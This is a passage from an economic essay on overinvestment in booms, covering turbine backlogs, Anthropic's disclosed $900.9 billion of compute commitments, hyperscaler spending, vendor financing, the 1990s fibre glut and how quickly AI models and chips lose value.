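*Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) uses records of individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies. Companies with a lot of debt completed projects early, even though this lowered long-run returns and the value of the projects. They did this most in the period before renegotiating their loans. The likely reason is that a finished well is better security for a loan than one the company might drill some day, so shareholders gave up some of the project's value to keep their lenders.

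The earlier arithmetic also applies when the threat comes from a lender instead of a rival. Suppose the firm that can gain 10 by building now or 29.5 by waiting might lose its credit, and with it the project, if it has no plant to show the bank. It should build now if the chance of that is above 66%, even if no other firm could build in its market.

In a boom, rapid building by indebted companies may reflect loan deadlines rather than confidence in demand. Heavy borrowing was common among the independent power producers, and some AI companies now borrow heavily to build data centres. The drilling result may not apply to AI companies, however, because a half-empty data centre may be much poorer security for a loan than a producing well.

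### Turbine slots for data centres

Data centres have brought back the queue for turbines. GE Vernova, which took over General Electric's turbine business, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. That backlog equals nearly two years of industry-wide sales at the height of the last boom. By November the company's backlog for all its products had reached $197 billion, and ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) names data centres as the main source of demand. Growth may be easing, though, as Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes the latest orders as strong but slower.

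Turbine makers are expanding cautiously given the length of the queue. In late 2025 GE Vernova planned to reach about 20 GW of turbines a year by the middle of 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its capacity over two years. At 24 GW a year, GE Vernova would need almost five years to clear its July backlog. Turbine makers have the same reason for caution as the memory makers, and their own last boom ended in a bust.

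Customers also have a reason to join the queue early, because a reservation is a cheap way to keep the option to wait. For the plant that costs 100, suppose a deposit of 10 holds a turbine for next year and counts towards the price. The firm pays the other 90 and builds in the good case, but loses the deposit and does not build in the bad case. The reservation is worth about 24, which is less than the 29.5 from waiting for free but far more than the 10 from building now. It also prevents a rival from taking the turbine in the meantime.

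A firm that reasons this way will reserve turbines for plants it has only an even chance of building. The backlog is then a poor forecast of how many power stations will open, especially when many customers are waiting for the same news. Martucci reports that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described the customer base as increasingly diverse. That would help if AI demand disappointed, but the data centre orders would probably still fall together.

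## The AI data centre buildout: who has committed what

A company that reserves a gas turbine can usually cancel and lose only its deposit. AI companies have also signed contracts that oblige them to pay for computing power for ten or twenty years. The press calls both "commitments" and often adds them together.

### Budgets and contracts

The largest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, the biggest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is up to $740 billion for the four, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This rise of up to 80% in one year exceeds the 60% that Samsung plans. The four companies' plans include some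 spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Signed contracts are much harder for a company to escape than a yearly budget, which it can cut the following year. By late October 2026 the five hyperscalers had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases that run for up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The total is more than four times what four of the five plan to spend in 2026, but some of the money is not due until the 2050s.

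AI developers have also made large commitments, but adding them to the $3 trillion would count many data centres twice. When a developer promises to rent computing power from Google, Google uses the rent to pay for buildings and chips that are already in its own total. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, whose costs OpenAI expects to share with Oracle and two investment firms, probably overlaps with Oracle's commitments in the same way.

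### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

The most detailed public account of a developer's commitments is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to register first with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed the statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The law penalises false statements in such filings, so they are better evidence of what a company has signed than a press release.

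In the 10 November version, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

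Anthropic's revenue is much smaller, but it rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, so sales would have to grow further to cover the $70.7 billion in obligations due over the next year.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that follows AI companies' filings, gives two projections of Anthropic's revenue for those four quarters. If growth continues to slow, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion, and the obligations would use up 87% of it. If revenue keeps rising by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion, and the obligations would use up 37%.

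Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than one quarter's revenue. The company is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

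Anthropic can draw on money from a share sale as well as next year's sales. Anthropic (2026) reported that the share sale closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Earlier versions of the filing allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares, so the company may have received less. Even so, the sale probably raised enough to cover most or all of the first year's obligations.

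### Why the press totals differ

Between September and November, news reports gave at least seven different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The October filing left the total blank, so reporters added up different sets of the contracts it described. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters story based on an earlier, confidential draft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn used the October version. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, used the amendment of 2 November, the first version to state a total.

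| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion or more | Kahn | cloud contracts, including SpaceX and smaller providers |
| $518 billion or more | KSL | six suppliers, at the amounts in the September draft |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–31 |
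| up to $750 billion | Kahn | cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | all purchase commitments and leases, as of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | all purchase commitments and leases, as of 10 November |

The figures are mostly compatible. In the September draft, Google's share was $111.1 billion, Amazon's $110 billion, Microsoft's $31.4 billion, Broadcom's $161.2 billion, xAI's up to $84.5 billion and AMD's more than $20 billion, for a total of $518 billion. By the end of October, the Microsoft contract had grown to $44.9 billion and the xAI contracts, now with xAI's owner, SpaceX, to as much as $120.5 billion. Some of the difference between the totals is therefore real growth within a few weeks.

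Forlini describes the $417 billion as a single deal signed on 31 December 2025. It is more likely the sum of many contracts, because it covers various providers and terms from one to 20 years. It is also unclear whether the final total includes the $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–31. Zinner (*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026) notes that the October filing left this estimate out of the table of commitments because the amount depends on delivery, pricing and other conditions.

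### Which promises are firm

Anthropic's largest cloud agreements are much more binding than other commitments. They are *take-or-pay contracts*, which oblige the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. It can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

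| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion to 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion to 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion to 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2 billion in the September draft | only after a default |
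| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of a larger contract | if Lambda does not secure a lease on its building |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rents out data centres that it acquired with the AI developer xAI. In June, Anthropic was due to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October that had risen to about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when Anthropic expects all the capacity to be available. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), one agreement has no exit until January 2027 and the other has none until March, after which either side can end them on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December onwards, less than a sixth of the headline figure.

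The notice period also means that Anthropic can't rely on the capacity, because SpaceX can leave too. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told SEC staff that it could easily rent the computers to someone else during the shortage, or use them for its own models. It will be most tempted to leave when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most.

Anthropic classed about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in its 2 November amendment as conditional or open to termination. That leaves roughly three-quarters firm, close to the 80% in the September draft. The SpaceX contracts are probably not in the conditional group, because Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion on that group in the first year, and the SpaceX capacity will cost more than that in two months. If the total includes the full SpaceX amount, the firm share is lower than three-quarters.

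In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Its spending on compute rose from 48 to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The short-term compute only partly explains the loss, since the quarter also included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

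### Why executives say they build early

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company arranges too little, customers go to competitors, and if it arranges too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand disappoints.

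Planning for the 10th percentile of forecast demand is very cautious. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 and brings in $2, roughly Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026. An extra unit gains $1 if customers want it and loses $1 if they don't, so it is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 50%. The company should plan for its median forecast. A company that stops at the 10th percentile turns down units it has a 90% chance of using, which makes sense only if an unused unit is at least nine times as bad as a missing one.

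An unused unit could hurt that much if paying for it bankrupted the company. A missing unit hurts less if the company can rent a replacement at short notice. If renting late costs $1.11 instead of $1, being a unit short costs only 11 cents, and the 10th percentile is about right. If it costs $1.50, the company should plan for about the 33rd percentile. Anthropic says its short-term compute costs significantly more, so fear of bankruptcy is probably the larger reason.

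Anthropic's third quarter is what we would expect of a company that planned conservatively, sold more than planned and had to rent expensive capacity in a hurry. The quarter is weaker evidence that Anthropic still plans this way. The company signed many of its largest contracts after Amodei spoke, and in Cape Fear's slower case the first year's obligations would leave $11 billion of revenue for staff and everything else. That looks affordable after the share sale, but the margin isn't wide.

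Leaders of richer companies have emphasized the opposite risk. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Alphabet the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Both companies have large advertising businesses that could absorb a mistake. In the calculation above, removing the danger of bankruptcy moves the best plan up from the 10th percentile towards the middle, so Amodei and the others could favour different plans even if they agree about demand.

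The people who made these statements were all raising money or defending their budgets to shareholders. Their fear of losing customers is still credible, because an executive who only wanted to reassure investors would have little reason to admit that the company might be overspending.

### From cash to debt

For years the hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their profits. By late October 2026, according to The Next Web, data centre construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more cash than their businesses brought in. Google had announced plans that spring to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

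Smaller companies have fewer other resources for repaying what they borrow. *Neoclouds* are firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as Lambda and Nscale, both of which have contracts with Anthropic. On 25 October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail. Musk's company competes with them for customers, so his post is weak evidence by itself. But in its November amendment Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that if this financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, Anthropic's capacity may arrive late, cost more or not arrive.

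Credit seems to have tightened for some companies but not others, since Anthropic sold its shares less than a month after Musk's post. Nervous lenders helped end the gas boom, and if neoclouds' lenders pulled back in a similar way, AI developers would lose capacity they are already counting on.

Some of the debt is owed by companies other than those that use the chips. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion. Broadcom, the chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would bear much of the loss.

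### Suppliers that pay their customers

In *circular financing*, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares it values at $10 billion, for a net $4 billion in cash. This is a bargain if the AI company does well, but if it fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and a large customer.

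In September 2025, Nvidia said it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. The two companies later settled on a much smaller investment.

Anthropic's filing gives the terms of several such deals:

- Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets.
- Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares, holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
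- Broadcom offered up to $42 billion of loans to pay the rent on chips that Anthropic leases from it.
- AMD, another chip designer, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion.

Broadcom's loans to Anthropic charge 9% interest, which Anthropic does not have to pay in cash as it accrues. The interest compounds instead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so each dollar borrowed and left unpaid for five years becomes a debt of $1.54.

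These shares, loans and offers come to at most about $103 billion, or 11% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with its suppliers. The rest has to come from customers and other investors. But supplier money matters more in the early years, because the offers from Broadcom, Google and Amazon total $77 billion, more than all of the obligations due in the first 12 months.

The conditions also make the money less reliable in a slump. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Google can defer the part of its money that depends on them, just when Anthropic would most need the cash. Amazon's milestones reward Anthropic for taking on more capacity, whether or not it has customers to fill it. In Dixit's model, the entrant considers the incumbent's sunk costs, but a rival judging how long Anthropic could hold out would also have to consider whether its suppliers would keep lending.

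### Waiting for power, permits and buildings

Some of the promised capacity doesn't exist yet, and its suppliers may fail to deliver it. The $213.8 billion that Anthropic classes as conditional includes contracts that depend on a supplier obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Nscale has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money. TeraWulf, a data centre owner, has leased out about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site under a 20-year lease, but will hand it over in stages across 2027 and 2028.

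Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the conditional money after September 2027, but either side can end the SpaceX contracts months before then. If SpaceX took its computers back in the spring of 2027, Anthropic might have to find replacements in a tight market before it had begun to receive capacity under its newer contracts.

Getting electricity can also cause delays, since a company that needs a new gas plant and has no place in the queue for turbines may wait years. Local opposition blocks or delays projects too. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, counted $64 billion of American data centres affected between May 2024 and March 2025. Most were delayed rather than blocked, which may cost a developer little if it can build elsewhere.

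Customers bear only part of the risk of late delivery. Anthropic's payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft begin only as the capacity becomes available, as Sean notes. Until then, the supplier bears the cost of the land and chips it has bought, and a supplier with heavy debts may not survive a long delay.

Delays can also make overbuilding more likely. While data centres wait for power, prices stay high and companies keep signing contracts, much as the ten shipowners kept ordering before any new ship had arrived.

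Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's partners will secure land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease the chips separately. It intends to commit to buildings early and choose chips later, when it knows more about its needs. This resembles a turbine deposit, but the saving may be modest because chips lose value quickly and buildings without chips earn nothing.

### Which motives fit the evidence

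The evidence for present demand is strong. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic also paid a high price for extra compute in the third quarter, which a company trying only to impress its rivals would have little reason to do.

But Anthropic uses most of its compute to compete for future customers rather than to serve current ones. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, while Zinner puts compute and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion. Roughly three-quarters of that spending therefore went elsewhere, chiefly to developing new models. Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing alone, which may include other research costs. Demand from current customers also can't justify contracts that run to 2045.

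The best-supported motive is securing scarce inputs. Anthropic told investors in the September draft that compute availability would be the main limit on demand. This could be an excuse for large commitments, but prices support the claim, since compute rented at short notice costs much more than compute reserved years ahead. Anthropic's main suppliers are also its competitors and might prioritise their own AI products when capacity runs short. A long contract partly protects Anthropic from this.

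Fear of a shortage is hard to separate from racing, because a lone AI company would have few other buyers to compete with and little reason to worry. Each reservation leaves less for the other companies and gives them a reason to reserve earlier, even if none of them wants to harm the others. Container lines had the same reason to order ships early.

There is also direct evidence of a race for customers. Amodei, Pichai and Zuckerberg all describe falling behind as a serious risk, and Amodei says disappointed customers would go to competitors. This fits preemption better than Spence's or Dixit's deterrence, because the companies expect their rivals to stay and want to serve the customers first. Amodei's low-growth planning suggests that the risk of bankruptcy restrains at least one company.

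Deterrence has the least support. A threat works only if rivals can see it, and the terms of Anthropic's contracts were confidential until it needed to sell shares. Its first announcement of the SpaceX deal gave the size of the data centre but not the price, the length or any right to cancel. DuPont, by contrast, publicised its De Lisle plant early. Hyperscalers publish their budgets, but they have to keep their shareholders informed, and none can expect a large budget to drive out equally rich rivals. Their spending may still make it harder for neoclouds to survive, particularly while credit is tight. Cahn's argument that overbuilding favours companies able to bear large losses could therefore prove right, even if nobody built for that reason.

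## How AI differs from the earlier booms

People who doubt the AI buildout often compare it with the American fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Telecom companies expected demand to grow extremely fast, raised billions of dollars and took loans from their own suppliers. Many went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground, and other companies were still finding uses for them a decade later.

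### Nineteen national networks

A fibre-optic cable carries data as light through thin strands of glass. To build a route, a company obtains the right to dig along a railway, highway or pipeline, buries protective pipes and pulls cable through them. It adds lasers and switches later, as traffic requires, and until then the strands are called *dark*. Digging again is expensive, so companies bury many more strands than they need at first.

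Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, traced network routes in the United States through company filings and press releases. The country had four large national networks in the early 1990s and 19 national networks by 2001. Their combined length grew from about 135,000 miles in 1997 to 396,000 in 2001. But the companies sold and swapped long-term rights to each other's pipes and fiber strands, and each counted the shared routes in its own network. Without the shared routes, the total grew from 115,000 miles to 211,000.

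Hogendorn concludes that the digging was moderate but the sharing was excessive, because it let many companies sell the same service and drive down prices. This is only partly convincing, because industry revenue per mile of owned route still fell by about a third between 1995 and 2001, and counting miles of route leaves out how many dark strands each route held.

Hogendorn also tested for preemption with a method economists had used on chemical plants. Small companies tended to expand when their rivals did, while large ones tended to hold back, which suggests preemption by the small companies. The evidence is weaker for owned routes. It also rests on only about 100 yearly observations, with total telecom industry revenue as a stand-in for demand.

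### Traffic that doubled every year

The most famous forecast of the boom was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than 12-fold a year. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen) reports that the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998, and that its only source was the network company WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010) explains in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that WorldCom's executives were mostly describing the capacity of their own network, not internet traffic.

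Internet traffic did double every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, but growth then slowed to about 100% a year. Over four years, the earlier rate would multiply traffic by about 25,000, compared with 16 at the slower rate. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T during the boom, described the slowdown in *Internet growth myths* and expected the glut to take a long time to clear.

Even the slower rate of traffic growth should have filled the cables, because the miles of long-distance fibre grew only about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The glut came largely from better equipment, which let each strand carry far more data.

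Estimates of unused fibre vary because they measure different things. Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use in 2002. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) cites a Merrill Lynch estimate that companies had lit 35% of their fibre but used only 3% of the working capacity on average. The bank's 2002 estimate, which counted backup capacity, was 10.7%. Networks need room for peaks, and their historical average use was about 15%, so the working equipment was less idle than the headlines implied.

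In 2002 the industry's trade association predicted a shortage by 2003. But companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the next decade, which suggests that the sceptics were right.

### Loans from suppliers

Equipment makers also used circular financing by lending to their customers. Lucent, one of the largest, committed $5.7 billion of credit to customers in 2000, and its rival Nortel had $4.1 billion in similar commitments at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Treasury & Risk (2002) blames Lucent's lending on a sales team that ignored warnings about customers' credit to maintain the double-digit revenue growth investors liked.

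In 1998 Lucent agreed to supply Winstar, which sold wireless data connections to businesses, and to finance up to $2 billion of equipment. Lucent had lent Winstar about $700 million by April 2001, when Winstar filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, alleging that it had broken their agreement (Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001)). A judge later ordered Lucent to pay Winstar's estate $244 million, according to CFO. Nortel gave its customer NETtel $150 million of credit. After NETtel failed, the top bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

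AI suppliers' deals with their customers carry a similar risk, but Google, Amazon and Broadcom have large profits from other customers to absorb a loss. Lucent, by contrast, used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2000 alone.

### What happened to the cables

The telecom industry had more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years, or 88% in total. Corning, the largest maker of fibre, shut down plants and laid off 12,000 workers (Berkeley Daily Planet, 2002).

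Other uses for the cables developed slowly. Between 2005 and 2011 the share of American research universities and similar institutions with a dark-fibre link to their internet provider rose from 29% to 47%. Wireless companies leased strands to connect their cell towers. In 2011 the industry laid more new fibre than in any year since 2000, although much of the old fibre was still dark.

### The cases side by side

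Lifespans for plants and ships are rough.

| | Titanium dioxide, 1970s | Memory chips, 2006–09 | Shipping, 2006–16 | Gas power, 1998–2005 | Fibre, 1997–2002 | AI compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest investment | $165 million plant | $3 billion factory | one ship | one plant, at about $1 million per MW | leased strands in another firm's cable | a rented server, or $8.2 billion for a large campus |
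| Time to build | 5–6 years | 2 years or more | 2–4 years | 2–3 years | often under a year per route | several years if it needs new grid power |
| Useful life | decades | a few years at the leading edge | about 25 years | 30 years or more | 25–30 years by design | decades for buildings, a few years for chips |
| Resale value | low | falls quickly | active market, near scrap value in a slump | a new owner can run the plant | cable can't move, equipment can | chips can move, but their value is uncertain |
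| Rivals | one low-cost leader and weaker firms | about seven | 17 container lines, many more bulk owners | dozens | 19 national networks | five hyperscalers, several developers, over 200 neoclouds |
| Financing | DuPont's own cash | profits, loans, state aid | loans, long hire contracts | heavy borrowing | shares, loans, supplier credit | profits, debt, share sales, supplier money |
| Demand growth | 4–5% a year forecast, about zero to 1977 | a computer boom that fell short | strong until 2007, then a slump | 2–3% a year | about 100% a year | Anthropic's revenue up twelvefold in a year |
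| Outcome | DuPont gained share and rivals shelved plants | $10 billion lost, three main makers left | years of low rates, Hanjin failed | three large bankruptcies, plants busy later | over 60 bankruptcies, cables used later | unknown, with compute scarce |

Fast growth does not rule out a bust. Demand for fibre grew much faster than demand for pigment or electricity, yet fibre had the most bankruptcies, because companies had built and borrowed for even faster growth.

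### Bigger than the railways?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares yearly investment in AI with that in earlier American booms, each as a share of US GDP.

| Boom | Years | Average investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–90 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–25 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–73 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–32 | 2.8% |

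The AI figure is a forecast, while the other four are records of past spending. It assumes that the United States adds 200 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, the most that announced plans would allow, to the roughly 50 GW it already has. A 200-megawatt (MW) campus costs about $8.2 billion, so adding 200 GW would cost $8.2 trillion over eight years. If companies build only half as much, the share falls to 1.4%, below that of the highways.

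About two-thirds of the $8.2 billion pays for computing hardware. Buildings and power connections cost the other $2.6 billion, which comes to about 0.9% of GDP a year in the forecast. The lasting part of the AI buildout would therefore be closer in size to the whole telecom boom than to the railways. The comparison is rough because the earlier totals also included equipment that wore out sooner than track or cable.

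The forecast also counts each campus's hardware once. If chips last five or six years, companies would have to replace the first ones before 2032, and the yearly cost would be higher.

### How quickly AI models lose value

The short life of the assets is the largest difference between AI and most of the earlier booms. The most precise measurements of asset life are for AI models, not chips. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data on 358 model versions from 41 companies, from February 2024 to October 2026. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from most AI companies. A released version doesn't change, so it loses value because of competition, not wear.

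A typical frontier model (one in the top tenth by ability at release) lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the company's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss.

Models turn over quickly because companies release new ones so often. Zhang and colleagues count about 11 releases a year that rank in the top tenth. They also followed a leading model from each of four companies. Over its life, each model faced 48 to 74 rival releases of similar or greater ability, more than one every two weeks, and 7 to 19 successors from its own maker. Companies announce a version's retirement after about 11 months, when its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak.

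These figures measure shares of a market whose revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. In dollars, the typical version still on sale a year later earned about as much on OpenRouter as it had at the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest AI companies' revenue, that version's income would have fallen by 67–78%. Businesses with long contracts probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can do so by changing one line of text. The half-life of a version's market share was nine weeks in programming, but versions did not lose share in translation.

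### How long chips last

A data centre can run a new model on old chips, so these estimates are a poor guide to how long the chips will earn money. Cloud companies make their own estimates when they depreciate their servers. Microsoft, Alphabet and the neocloud CoreWeave use six years, and Meta uses five and a half. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate to five years for some of its servers, citing the pace of progress in AI.

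Servers that cost $60 billion reduce a company's reported profits by $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and by $20 billion a year if it expects three. Managers therefore have a reason to assume that servers will last a long time, and auditors can't easily prove them wrong while the chips are new.

Some evidence suggests that older chips stay in use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. He also said that a batch of H100 chips from 2022 had rented again at 95% of the original price when a contract ended. A Google executive said around the same time that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were running at full capacity. Both companies benefit from the belief that chips last. Nvidia sells new chips, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the opposite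 interest. He joked in March 2025 that nobody would want the previous generation once the new chips shipped in volume.

Chips in constant use can still be a bad investment. Suppose 1 MW of AI servers costs $40 million, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, and earns $20 million in its first year. Running the servers all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If income halves every year, the servers still earn $0.6 million in the sixth year, enough to cover the electricity, so the owner keeps running them. But their income over the six years totals only $39.4 million, less than they cost to buy. If income instead falls by 25% a year, the six-year total is about $66 million. The servers run all the time in both cases, so rental prices are better evidence of their value than how much they are used.

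Scarce electricity can shorten the time a chip stays in use. An owner without spare power has to remove old servers to make room for new ones instead of running both. If the old servers earn $5 million a year and new ones would earn $20 million in their place, replacing them pays for itself in under three years. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, and in 2026 both chips and electricity are scarce.

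The price of AI output is also falling. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it fell by 71% a year at constant quality. Chips lose income more slowly because better models also get more out of old chips, but the falling price is still a reason to doubt that rental income will hold steady for six years.

### Buildings and power connections

Buildings and grid connections should outlast several generations of chips. Getting a connection can take years, so an existing one should be valuable to the next owner even if the chips are not. The value of the buildings is less certain. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5–10 kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 and needs liquid cooling, so many older data centres do not suit AI. Buildings designed for today's chips could likewise be unsuitable for later ones.

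Much of the outside lending is for these longer-lived assets. Meta's Hyperion project will have about 2 GW of capacity and cost around $30 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, buildings and power for 2 GW would cost about $26 billion, so the project probably doesn't include the chips. Its owners borrowed $27 billion, which they must repay by 2049, but Meta rents the site for only four years at a time, starting in 2029. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta must pay the difference. The lenders are therefore relying on Meta as much as on the site's value.

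This reduces the risk that lenders end up with worthless chips, but some loans depend on chips, such as the debt financing Anthropic's leased Google chips.

### After a glut

A glut of short-lived assets can clear sooner. Suppose an industry has 150 units of capacity and customers for 100, and nobody orders more. If the units are chips that last five years and their ages are evenly spread, 30 wear out each year, and the excess is gone in 20 months. If they last 25 years, like ships, only six wear out each year, and clearing the excess takes more than eight years. After a boom, though, most of the units are new. If all 150 chips are a year old, none will wear out for another four years.

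Growing demand can do more than wear to end a glut. If demand doubles every year, it absorbs the extra 50 units in about seven months, however long the units last. Fibre traffic doubled every year, but the glut still lasted most of a decade because better equipment kept adding capacity to the cables. More efficient models could similarly add capacity to data centres.

A glut would hurt suppliers sooner than data centre owners. Companies that replace chips every few years buy many of them even when they aren't expanding, and they can postpone those purchases, so chip and memory makers could lose orders quickly, as Corning did.

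An AI bust would leave less of lasting use than the fibre bust did. A university that leased dark fibre in 2005 got cable designed to last about another 20 years. After an AI bust, a buyer could expect similarly lasting value only from the buildings and power connections, which make up about a third of the cost of a campus. Gas plants from 2002 were still useful when fuel became cheaper a decade later, but chips would be nearly worthless after that long.

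AI companies also have to keep spending to stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a company's lead in ability over its main rivals shrinks by 39–50% a year. They also estimate that a model that cost $100 million to $1 billion to train would need to be earning at a yearly rate of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost by itself. Companies can still make money because they reuse research and build several versions from one expensive training run.

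### Can chips keep rivals out?

In Dixit's model, firm A keeps firm B out by installing 40 units of capacity when B's entry cost is 100, because B would then only break even. Suppose instead that the 40 units are chips that wear out after one period, and that B pays its entry cost only once. B still breaks even in the first period. In the second period, A has to buy new chips, so the two firms choose their capacity at the same time, and each installs 20 units and earns 400. B therefore enters, and A gains nothing by trying to keep it out.

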